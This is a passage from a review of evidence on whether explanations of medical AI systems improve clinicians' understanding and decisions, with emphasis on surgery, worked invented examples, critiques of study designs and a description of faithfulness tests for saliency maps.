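| One rule, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All rules, smaller tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| All rules, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The explanation with the highest rating produced the most errors, but the differences in rating were not significant, so they don't show that people preferred the explanation that confused them. The ratings also did not reflect the fourfold difference in error.

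Many participants chose the wrong one of several cholesterol measures. Phrases such as "even if not a heavy smoker" also led about half or more of them to leave out the feature mentioned, although the model had used it. A surgeon could easily make the same mistake with a sentence like "high risk even if kidney function is normal".

The paper gives no baseline for the error. Ticking features at random would give an average error of 0.50, but ticking none can give a lower one. If a tree uses four of 11 features, an empty form has an error of 4/11, or 0.36. Depending on how many features the larger tree used, an error of 0.30 may not be much better than that of an empty form.

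Sivaprasad and colleagues used the ticks from before each explanation only to measure how much people changed their answers, but their results also give a minimum for the initial error, because every changed answer was wrong either before or after. With the SHAP list, participants changed 42% of their answers on average and ended with 12% wrong, so at least 30% must have been wrong at the start. They evidently learned something from the list about which features counted. With all the rules of the larger tree, they changed 35% and ended with 30% wrong, so the minimum initial error is only 5%. That explanation may have improved people's answers, made them worse or had no effect.

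Ticks show whether a clinician knows that a factor matters but not how much they think it matters. The following invented example uses weights instead. A model predicts serious complications after surgery from three factors, each on the same scale:

| Invented data | Model's weight | Clinician's belief | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon booked an intensive care bed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
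| Poor kidney function | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Older age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

mean absolute error = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.13

This clinician's error of 0.13 is slightly worse than the 0.11 that someone who knew nothing about the model would get by giving each factor a weight of one third. It is the same as the average error of someone who knew the three weights but assigned them to the factors at random. Without these comparisons, an error of 0.13 would sound small.

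This task is harder to apply to a deep network, which has no short list of weights to use as an answer key. Researchers would have to take the weights from an explanation method such as SHAP, as Sivaprasad and colleagues did for one of their five explanations. If the method misdescribes the network, clinicians who read its explanation correctly will score well and still be wrong about the network. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* makes the related argument that users reach a truthful understanding only if the explanation is faithful and complete and either fits or corrects what they already believe. The two prediction tasks avoid this problem because their answers come from running the model.

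### Spotting reliance on the wrong thing

For the fourth task, researchers need cases in which they know the model relied on something irrelevant. The melanoma model that reacted to surgical ink would be suitable. Researchers could show a clinician images of 20 moles that the model labelled as melanoma, including five that it no longer labels as melanoma once the ink is removed from the image. The clinician would then flag the labels that seem to depend on ink.

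A clinician who flags all 20 cases catches all five flawed ones but passes none of the 15 sound ones, for an average of 50%. One who flags four flawed cases and three sound ones catches 80% of the flawed cases and passes 80% of the sound ones, for an average of 80%.

The labels should be medically correct in both groups. Otherwise the clinician could find the flawed cases by noticing wrong diagnoses, without considering what the model relied on. A correct output with a bad reason is also harder to catch in practice, because nothing about the patient alerts the clinician.

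### Knowing the model and knowing the disease

Suppose the clinician in the invented example studies an explanation and learns the model's weights exactly. Their error falls to zero because they can predict every output and how any change to the inputs would affect it. They might still wrongly believe that booking an intensive care bed causes complications. In this example, surgeons book beds for patients they are already worried about, so cancelling the bed would take away care and leave the patient just as ill.

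None of the first three tasks would reveal this mistake, because they ask only about the model. The fourth might not either, since a booked bed is a reasonable thing for a model to use in predicting complications. The test therefore needs pairs of questions:

- If someone changed the entry for the bed from "yes" to "no", what would happen to the predicted risk?
- If the hospital cancelled the bed and changed nothing else, what would happen to the patient's actual risk?

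The predicted risk would fall but the actual risk would not. A clinician who confuses the model with the disease would probably answer "falls" to both questions. If the only options are "falls" and "does not fall", someone guessing gets both right a quarter of the time. Some pairs of questions should have the same answer to both, so that nobody can score well by always giving opposite answers. Smoking would work for such a pair if the model adds risk for it, because stopping well before surgery lowers both the predicted risk and the patient's actual risk.

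The correct answers to questions about patients have to come from outside the model, preferably from randomised trials. This restricts the questions to treatments and risks that researchers have studied well. The invented surgical records described earlier could provide one question at each of Pearl's levels: which patients fared worse in the records, what would happen if surgeons treated everyone, and whether treatment would have prevented a particular patient's complication. The correct answer to the last question is a range of probabilities, from 25% to 100%.

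One objection to testing clinicians' knowledge of the model is that they need to know about the patient instead. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues from decision theory that an explanation is valuable if it helps the user learn about the state of the world on which a good decision depends, such as whether the patient recovers. It observes that many explanation methods are not designed to provide this information directly. By that standard, a clinician's perfect score on a test of the model's weights has no value in itself. Knowing what the model relies on may still be indirectly valuable if it helps a surgeon decide when to ignore the model, but researchers would have to show that separately.

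### What health studies have measured

Health researchers rarely use such tests. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and included 82 studies in which users evaluated explanations from a working AI model. Researchers measured understanding in 33 of these studies, more than any other property, but in 17 of the 33 they relied only on users' own reports. The reviewers found this surprising because people tend to overestimate their own understanding.

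It lists only three studies with behavioural measures of understanding, and in two the participants had no formal medical training. One of the two is the heart-disease study by Sivaprasad and colleagues. In the other, Srivastava and colleagues tested what people remembered and learned from a chatbot that explained the causes of cancer.

Only Morais and colleagues tested medical experts. They showed the experts explanations of a system's cancer diagnosis and asked them to name the three factors that had most influenced the diagnosis and to explain the result in their own words. Most could pick out the major and minor factors, but they did not think the methods explained how the system had reached its diagnosis. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use this result to show that understanding an explanation is different from understanding the model. The experts could name the top three factors by finding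 the longest bars on a chart, so that question tested only whether they could read the chart. To test their knowledge of the model, the researchers would have had to remove the chart and ask about another patient.

Researchers in several other studies recorded what users did, but for other purposes. Panigutti and colleagues asked participants to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack before and after seeing the AI's advice, and calculated the "weight of advice", the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's that they moved. If a clinician's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 50% and the clinician changes to 35%, the weight is 15/30 = 0.5. The clinician would score the same if the AI's estimate were wrong, so the weight measures influence rather than understanding.

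Chanda and colleagues compared clinicians' stated reasons for diagnosing skin lesions with the machine's explanations for the same lesions. A large overlap is reassuring, but it can occur even if the clinicians know nothing about the machine, provided both have learned the same signs of melanoma.

Other studies came closer to testing whether people can spot a fault. Qu and colleagues asked participants without medical training to accept or reject a system's categories for 12 medical articles. The system had categorised six of them wrongly, so guessing would have scored 50%. Lee and Chew, who studied assessments of rehabilitation exercises, counted how often people accepted wrong outputs and how often they rejected right ones. Both studies tested whether people noticed a wrong output, but they don't show whether people would notice a right output with a wrong reason.

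Hegselmann and colleagues had health experts directly inspect the reasons behind a model's predictions of readmission to intensive care. The model consisted of separate curves, each showing how the predicted risk changed with one factor, and the experts could remove any curve they considered problematic. Researchers could turn such an audit into a test by planting a few false curves and counting how many the experts find and how many sound curves they remove by mistake.

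Existing questionnaires also contain statements that researchers could turn into tests. Users of CORONET, a tool that recommends how to manage patients, rated their agreement with the statement "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases". Researchers could instead show users ten recommendations and ask which are wrong.

Many of the studies were also small. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions. A behavioural test with so few clinicians could detect a very large effect but would probably miss the moderate improvement that a better display might bring.

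### Drawing out a clinician's mental model

Fixed questions can only detect misunderstandings that the researchers thought of in advance. Hoffman and colleagues describe several ways to draw out what a user believes about a system, and the strengths and weaknesses of each. The tasks they recommend include predicting the system's behaviour, looking back over it, drawing a diagram of how the system works, and explaining the system in one's own words.

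Asking surgeons to explain the pituitary system aloud can reveal beliefs that researchers may not have thought to ask about. A surgeon might say that the system "tracks" the carotid when the camera points elsewhere, which would be a dangerous belief if the system outlines only what is in view. However, someone has to judge the answers, so researchers would need at least two people to score each explanation independently. They would also need explanations from before the training for comparison, because free answers have no obvious chance level. Experts who cannot put their knowledge into words would score too low.

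Diagrams suit causal beliefs particularly well because arrows have a direction. Researchers could ask clinicians to draw one diagram of the model and another of the disease. In the invented example, the model diagram should have an arrow from the booked bed to the predicted risk. The disease diagram should have arrows from the patient's illness to both the bed and the complication, but none from the bed to the complication. A clinician who draws the same diagram twice has probably confused how the model predicts risk with what causes the complication.

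Stumpf and colleagues suggest adapting a method from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. In the established version, researchers freeze a simulation and question the operator before it continues. Situation awareness has three levels, and each can be tested in surgery with a question about the AI system. Perception is knowing what the system did ("which structures has it outlined?"). Comprehension is knowing why ("what in this view led it to draw the outline here?"). Projection is knowing what it will do next or in a similar situation ("what will happen to the outline if blood covers the bone?").

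They also advise recording users' confidence in each answer and analysing the questions one by one, since a total score can hide an important gap. For example, a surgeon could get nine of ten questions right but be certain of a wrong answer about when the system confuses a carotid with bone.

### Tests from medical education

Medical educators have long tested clinical reasoning, but mostly for purposes other than measuring causal understanding. In a script concordance test, the clinician reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and says how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. Educators score the answers against those of a panel of experienced clinicians. This tests how well someone weighs evidence, which in Pearl's terms is a question about association. A clinician could do well on it without knowing what would happen if a surgeon intervened to change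 the finding.

The same is true of most research on clinicians who use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies that measured outcomes such as diagnostic accuracy, detection rates, validated reasoning scores and reliance on the system. These outcomes matter, but a clinician can reach the right diagnosis by recognising a pattern. Sánchez describes how experienced clinicians store much of their knowledge as "illness scripts", which link the factors that predispose a patient to a disease with its mechanism and its signs. The links to the mechanism would be a good source of causal questions for a test, but its designers would still have to add questions about the machine and check that the combined test gives consistent results.

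### Whether anyone has tested surgeons

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report no study that set surgeons any of these four tasks, and surgery is not among the 18 medical fields they use to classify studies. Such a study could still exist, because their search ended in May 2024 and they excluded studies with a simulated AI, which would rule out work based on mock-ups like those in the pituitary survey. The pituitary studies also did not ask surgeons to predict where the system would draw its outline or when it would fail.

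Such a test would be fairly easy to run on recorded operations, with no risk to patients. Researchers could pause a video before the outline appears, ask the surgeon to draw where the system will place it and say how confident they are, and then show the system's outline. Half the pauses should fall on scenes where the system is known to do badly, such as those with blood or unusual anatomy. Researchers could then compare surgeons who had seen a certainty map during training with surgeons who had seen only plain outlines.

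## Controlled experiments: do explanations improve clinical decisions?

Clinicians who understand an AI system well may not make better decisions with it. To test whether explanations help, researchers need to compare decisions made with the AI's advice alone to decisions made with the same advice plus an explanation. Comparing explained advice with no AI can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the advice itself may account for any improvement.

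Results so far are mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI to make decisions, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of them measured whether explanations changed performance, usually as the share of correct decisions. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one concerned surgical guidance.

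This count is only a rough guide, because it gives small experiments, which can miss a real benefit, the same weight as large ones. The review also counts anything that researchers described as explaining, supporting or clarifying a decision as an explanation, so the 13 studies did not all test the same thing. Still, if explanations generally brought a large benefit, more than five of the 13 would probably have found it.

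### Right advice and wrong advice

Studies probably disagree largely because the AI was wrong more often in some than in others. Suppose a surgeon and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question for many patients and disagree about 20 of them, so one is wrong each time. The surgeon then sees the AI's answer and decides whether to switch. The table shows how many correct decisions the surgeon gains or loses.

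| Invented data | AI right in 15 of the 20 | AI right in 5 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: surgeon switches 40% of the time | 6 gained, 2 lost: **+4** | 2 gained, 6 lost: **−4** |
| Persuasive explanation: surgeon switches 80% of the time | 12 gained, 4 lost: **+8** | 4 gained, 12 lost: **−8** |
| Discriminating explanation: surgeon switches 80% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong | 12 gained, 1 lost: **+11** | 4 gained, 3 lost: **+1** |

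The persuasive explanation doubles both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, but it doesn't help the surgeon judge when to believe the AI. It could look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another only because the second included more wrong outputs. The discriminating explanation helps whether the advice is good or bad. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for this kind of "appropriate trust", not simply more trust.

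In their review, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice in two studies and made them more likely to accept wrong advice in three. One experiment, by Senoner and colleagues, found both effects, as would be expected if explanations merely made advice more persuasive, whether or not it was correct. In two other studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing an explanation of wrong advice, as one would hope.

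Wrong AI advice does harm even without an explanation. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong AI suggestions in mammography. In a review covering automation bias in mammography, Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect, but cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weaker designs. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy fell with incorrect AI advice in nine of ten studies, including a randomised trial in which clinicians predicted complications after surgery.

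Explanations should ideally protect clinicians from such errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a randomised survey that used written cases of hospitalised patients and included advice from biased models. Jackson and colleagues list the survey among the studies in which wrong advice lowered performance and among the six in which explanations had no effect.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly discouraging results from a larger experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with AI suggestions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to such displays, not any particular explanation method.

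Some clinicians may not use the explanation at all. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies by Naiseh and colleagues on cancer prescriptions. In the first, physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations they found redundant, complex or slow to read. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked only for confirmation of what they already thought. In the second, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

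### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tried to observe directly whether doctors use explanations to catch bad advice. In a hospital simulation suite, 19 intensive care doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked as they assessed a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor first chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, including similar training cases and the features that mattered most, and the doctor could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some unsafe.

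The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with a mean of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. The researchers attribute nearly all of this difference to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations did not clearly differ, with means of 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice.

This is weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations. Fixations on the explanations rose by about 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, but the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference of this kind. All four explanations appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Looking at an explanation, even for a long time, also doesn't show that a doctor understood it.

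Some doctors evidently resisted the unsafe advice. The doctors' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations, compared with 0.04 from the safe ones. Their fluid doses, however, were on average slightly closer to the unsafe recommendations (155 ml per hour away) than to the safe ones (171 ml per hour). These distances also depend on how extreme each recommendation was, so they measure resistance only roughly.

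The doctors rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

### Doses chosen with and without reasons

An earlier experiment by the same group had a larger sample and separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients each. The doctors saw some cases with no additional information and others with either what other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the features that had influenced it most.

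The AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by 90 ml per hour from those doctors chose for the same patients without help. With the explanation added, the shift was 85 ml per hour. For vasopressors, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore made almost no difference to how much the AI influenced the doctors.

The explanation could still be useful, because a good one should make doctors follow some recommendations more and others less, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The experiment couldn't test this because there is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so it measured influence rather than accuracy. But the doctors took about as long per case with an explanation (83 seconds) as without one (79 seconds), so they probably didn't study it closely. Several commented that the listed features made little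 physiological sense.

The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how closely they followed advice that came with an explanation. Trainees gave the explanations a mean rating of 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors gave them 1.97.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The study compared each dose with a reference answer, the dose recommended by three specialists. The clinicians chose doses first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds.

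| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explained advice than without AI. However, the last step, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation improved their doses. The rounds were also in the same order for everyone, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same patients for a third time, though nobody told the clinicians the cases were repeats.

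Confidence rose at every step, by more than the gain in accuracy seemed to justify. Senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Faulty reasons for a sound dose

He and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong explanations. For ten cases, they kept the AI's recommended dose but shuffled the explanation, so that it credited features with effects they did not have. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled reasons could make sense, even for a rare patient. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were wrong.

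The faulty explanations reduced the benefit of the AI's help and in some cases made it harmful, particularly for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians do read explanations. The experiment is one of the few in which researchers changed the AI's explanations without changing its advice.

It is less clear whether the clinicians reacted badly. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who kept a good dose but felt less sure of it would score lower. Losing confidence in a system that gives nonsensical reasons is sensible. If clinicians also abandoned good doses, the faulty reasons did harm, but the score doesn't separate the two reactions.

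In this experiment, He and colleagues had adjusted the method that produced the good explanations so that it agreed with medical knowledge. For example, they discouraged it from giving a fall in blood glucose as a reason for a higher dose. Specialists then judged 74.3% of the reasons to be fully correct, up from 52.5%, although the dosing model had not changed. A clinician might therefore make better decisions with these explanations and still be unable to retrace how the model reached the dose.

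### Experts and novices

In most fields, novices have more to gain from AI advice because they make more mistakes without it. They may also find it harder to recognise bad advice. Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally trusted AI less and followed it less often, and in two studies they were less likely to accept wrong advice. However, AI's effect on performance did not differ consistently between experts and non-experts. It was similar in nine studies, while AI helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two.

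The evidence on explanations is also mixed. In an experiment summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays and advice on them to 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists. Some of the X-rays had marks that explained the advice. The marks significantly improved accuracy among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) but not among the radiologists (p = 0.12). These p-values alone don't prove that the groups responded differently, because benefits of similar size could produce p-values on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

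Prinster and colleagues, who also studied chest X-rays, found nearly the opposite when the AI expressed low certainty, with explanations helping experts but not non-experts. A plausible reason is that an uncertain recommendation leaves more for the clinician to work out, and only an expert can check the explanation against the image. In a neurology experiment, by contrast, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

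For surgery, this suggests testing consultants and trainees separately. An explanation that helps a trainee find the sella may distract a consultant, and averaging their results could hide both effects.

### Heatmaps, examples and contrasting cases

Some forms of explanation may work better than others. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of a particular decision had more effect than general information about how a model works and how well it performs. The decision-specific explanations improved performance in one study and increased agreement with the AI in another. Two studies that compared different explanations of particular decisions found no difference between them.

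Ud Din and colleagues examined types of explanation in their review of 51 studies on medical images. Heatmaps and similar displays of influential features were by far the most common. Clinicians often rated these displays well, but in the better studies they rarely improved diagnosis. In one of these studies, with 28 clinicians assessing breast images, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. In a smaller study, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it had misclassified.

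Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives look more promising in the review. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 10 clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust in the AI matched its reliability better than when they saw a single prediction.

There is good reason to expect this, because a heatmap supports the answer the AI has already given, whereas a case for the opposite diagnosis gives the clinician something to check that answer against. But the evidence is thin. An improvement of 2.1 percentage points is small, and both studies had few participants. The largest study in favour of example-based explanations tested 118 non-experts and measured their trust, satisfaction and understanding, not whether they made better clinical decisions.

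### Corrections to named features

The concept-based models described earlier let clinicians correct a named feature, which changes the output. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested this with 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that predicted 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then whether the lesion was malignant. The doctors could correct any feature with a slider. One group also saw saliency maps.

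Seven of the 12 doctors made a total of 93 corrections. Their diagnoses were 78.6% correct, compared with 78.0% for the doctors who made none (p = 0.46). Since the doctors chose whether to use the sliders, even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. Every doctor also had the AI's help, so the study can't show whether the AI improved their diagnoses.

The corrections mostly made the features more accurate, but not the model's diagnosis. Only 14 of the 93 changed the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the model weighed the features differently from the doctors. A doctor could therefore correct a feature that seemed crucial and learn that the model had hardly used it, which is useful to know about the model even if it doesn't help that patient.

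Doctors also agreed with the model's first diagnosis less often on images where they made corrections (65.6%) than on images where they made none (81.8%). Because the model was right on 70% of the images, the researchers interpret the lower figure as better-calibrated trust. A simpler explanation is that doctors made corrections when they already disagreed with the model.

Doctors gave almost the same SCS ratings whether or not they made corrections. Doctors who saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75.0% for those without them, but gave slightly lower SCS scores (0.67 against 0.68). They also agreed less that the explanations had helped them understand causality (mean 2.80 against 3.17 out of 5). The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.09), so the study is not good evidence that the maps helped. It also gives no reason to think that higher SCS scores go with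 better decisions.

### Experiments with surgeons

In the best surgical experiment on explanations, by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain scans under three conditions, one after another. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction, a significant improvement. With a saliency map as well, they were right 88.5% of the time, which was not a significant further gain.

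If all 35 read every scan, each condition had 875 readings, and the saliency map added about seven correct ones. The reviewers also mention that when neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the explanation, 31% of the changes were for the worse. If the other 69% were for the better, a net gain of seven would take about 18 changes, of which 12 or 13 were improvements and five or six were new errors. The map would then have changed only about one reading in 50.

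An experiment with two separate groups would need roughly 26,000 independent decisions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit this small, a true rise from 87.7% to 88.5%. The neurosurgeons' result makes a large benefit unlikely for this type of map and task, but it doesn't rule out a slight one.

The same experiment shows why summaries of this research need careful reading. Ud Din and colleagues include it among the 23 of 34 studies (68%) that they classify as showing a positive effect of explanations on decisions. They cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction. Jackson and colleagues appear to count the same experiment among the six in which explanations had no effect. The 68% therefore partly measures how much AI advice helps, with or without explanations.

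Two other experiments involved surgical specialists. In one, 16 orthopaedic specialists did not diagnose more accurately when researchers added coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions. In the other, ear, nose and throat specialists agreed with the AI more often when the explanation was about the individual patient than when it described the model in general. Agreeing more often would improve their decisions only if the AI's advice was usually right.

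The available experiment on identifying anatomy in the operating view, described in *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*, tested the AI's advice rather than explanations of it. Participants outlined the sella on still images, then saw the AI's outline and could revise their own. More than half of the surgeons changed their outline, and performance improved significantly. Medical students improved most, with the overlap between their outline and the true sella rising by more than 12 percentage points on the Dice score.

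These figures show that surgeons take an AI outline seriously and that this helps on average. They don't show how many surgeons replaced a good outline with a worse one, or whether an explanation would have prevented it. It is also unclear who gains most. Jackson and colleagues list a 2024 study of AI-assisted surgical scene recognition, by Williams and colleagues, as one of two in which experts benefited more. This is probably the same experiment, in which case the two reviews contradict each other.

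Surgeons prefer certainty displays to other explanations of such outlines, but these displays have not been shown to improve their decisions. The online trial by Hudson, Khan and colleagues, described earlier, found no significant gain in accuracy. The group's review mentions unpublished simulation studies in which AI support narrowed the gap between experts and novices, but it gives no figures and attributes the effect to the AI support as a whole, not to certainty displays.

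Evidence from outside surgery suggests that displaying an AI's certainty could sometimes worsen clinicians' performance. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which clinicians read heart tracings more accurately when they could see how certain the AI was. But their performance fell when the AI displayed high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking. In pituitary surgery, the most dangerous kind of error would be an outline that overlaps a carotid artery and is displayed with high certainty.

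### Explained feedback in surgical training

Besides helping surgeons decide about patients, explanations could help them learn. Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, randomised 12 medical students to two kinds of feedback on their suturing. A computer measured from video how far each of the student's hands was turned and the distance between thumb and index finger, then compared these measurements with the averages of five experts.

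Students in the explained group saw the three largest differences between their measurements and the expert average. For each one, they read whether their measurement was above or below the average and watched a short clip of an expert making the same movement. Students in the other group watched an expert place a complete suture. All students practised twice before the feedback and twice after it.

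The researchers measured each student's distance from the expert average as a fraction of that average, before and after the feedback. This gap shrank by 0.46 in the group given explained feedback and grew by 0.55 in the video group. The difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.254), and results varied widely between students. With 12 students and four rounds of practice, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

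Both groups became more confident, from a mean of 3.58 to 4.92 out of 10, and their mean ratings of how well they understood the feedback were the same. These self-reports would therefore not have shown a difference even if one kind of feedback had taught the students more.

Moving closer to the expert average also does not necessarily mean suturing better. An expert's hand position may result from good technique, in which case copying the position would not produce the technique. To test whether suturing improved, researchers would also need to measure the quality of the wound closure.

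A longer programme in pituitary surgery had better results. *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* reports that surgeons performed significantly better in real operations after six months of dedicated coaching with software that divides recordings into operative steps. The software made it easy to find the important parts of a recording, but the coaching itself may well account for much of the improvement.

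### Simulated advice and still images

In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a working AI. This is the best way to answer some questions, because researchers can give the same advice with and without an explanation, choose when the advice is wrong, and include dangerous recommendations without risk to a patient. For example, Nagendran and colleagues could not ethically have tested unsafe vasopressor doses at a real patient's bedside.

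However, invented errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A working model tends to fail on difficult images, such as those where blood covers the bone, and the surgeon is likely to struggle with them too. If researchers instead place an error in a clear view, surgeons will probably catch it more often than they would in practice. Researchers can therefore use simulated advice to show that an explanation can change decisions, but not to measure how often it would prevent an error with a particular system. Whether explanations improve or worsen decisions overall can even depend on how many errors the researchers include, as the invented table of disagreements illustrates.

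Still images leave out much of what surgeons normally use to check an outline. During an operation, a surgeon can move the endoscope, wash away blood or listen for an artery with a Doppler probe. An experiment with still images may therefore exaggerate over-reliance. But a surgeon looking at a still image isn't also trying to control a bleed. In one experiment on lung cancer diagnosis, time limits made doctors less accurate without AI, but with AI they performed as well as doctors who had no limit, because they relied on its advice. Under the same pressure they might also have followed wrong advice more readily.

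Short experiments can't show how trust develops either. A surgeon who has watched a system outline the sella correctly a hundred times may stop reading its explanations, or may have learned where it tends to fail. Only one of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies followed clinicians over time, and it lasted two weeks.

The few studies in clinical practice disagree. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another study, across three centres, diagnosis improved significantly. The two studies differed in specialty and explanation design, so it's hard to say what caused the different results.

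Larger trials in patients are feasible. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which an AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. That trial compared colonoscopy with and without AI, so a trial of explanations would need a third group in which clinicians also saw the reasons for the AI's marks.

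## Tests of whether an explanation matches the machine's computation

An explanation that a clinician understands may still not match what the machine computed. Careful reading won't reveal the mismatch if the stated reason is medically sound, as when an explanation cites a mole's irregular border but the model's output depended on surgical ink. To detect it, someone has to change the image, the model or the stated reasons and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

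Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. They set four conditions for the written reasoning of language models, and the first three apply equally well to saliency maps:

- Relevance: changing a stated reason changes the output.
- Dependence: the output results from the stated reasons, which are not just a justification for an answer the model reached in another way.
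- Completeness: the explanation leaves out no decisive factor.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic.

The fourth condition, soundness, is questionable because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly should show the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but later call all four conditions necessary. The tests below check only the first three, and no single test covers all three.

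### Removing the regions that a map marks as important

If a saliency map is faithful, hiding the regions it marks should change the model's output more than hiding other regions. Researchers usually test this in four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by the map.
2. Hide the top-ranked patch, rerun the model and record its confidence in the original output.
3. Hide the next patch and repeat until the whole image is hidden.
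4. Plot confidence against the share of the image hidden, and calculate the area under the curve.

A smaller area means confidence fell sooner, which suggests a more faithful map. In an invented example, a model is 90% confident that a video frame shows an unsafe dissection, and the researchers divide the frame into four patches.

| Share of image hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
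| Confidence, hiding patches in the map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Confidence, hiding patches in random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The first area is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375, where the numbers in brackets are the average confidence over each step. The random order is needed for comparison because confidence eventually falls whatever the order. An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better.

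*Soft-CAM* (2025), which presents medical image models designed to explain themselves, applied the removal test only to images that the model had classified correctly. This leaves out the model's errors, which are the outputs a surgeon most needs to recognise.

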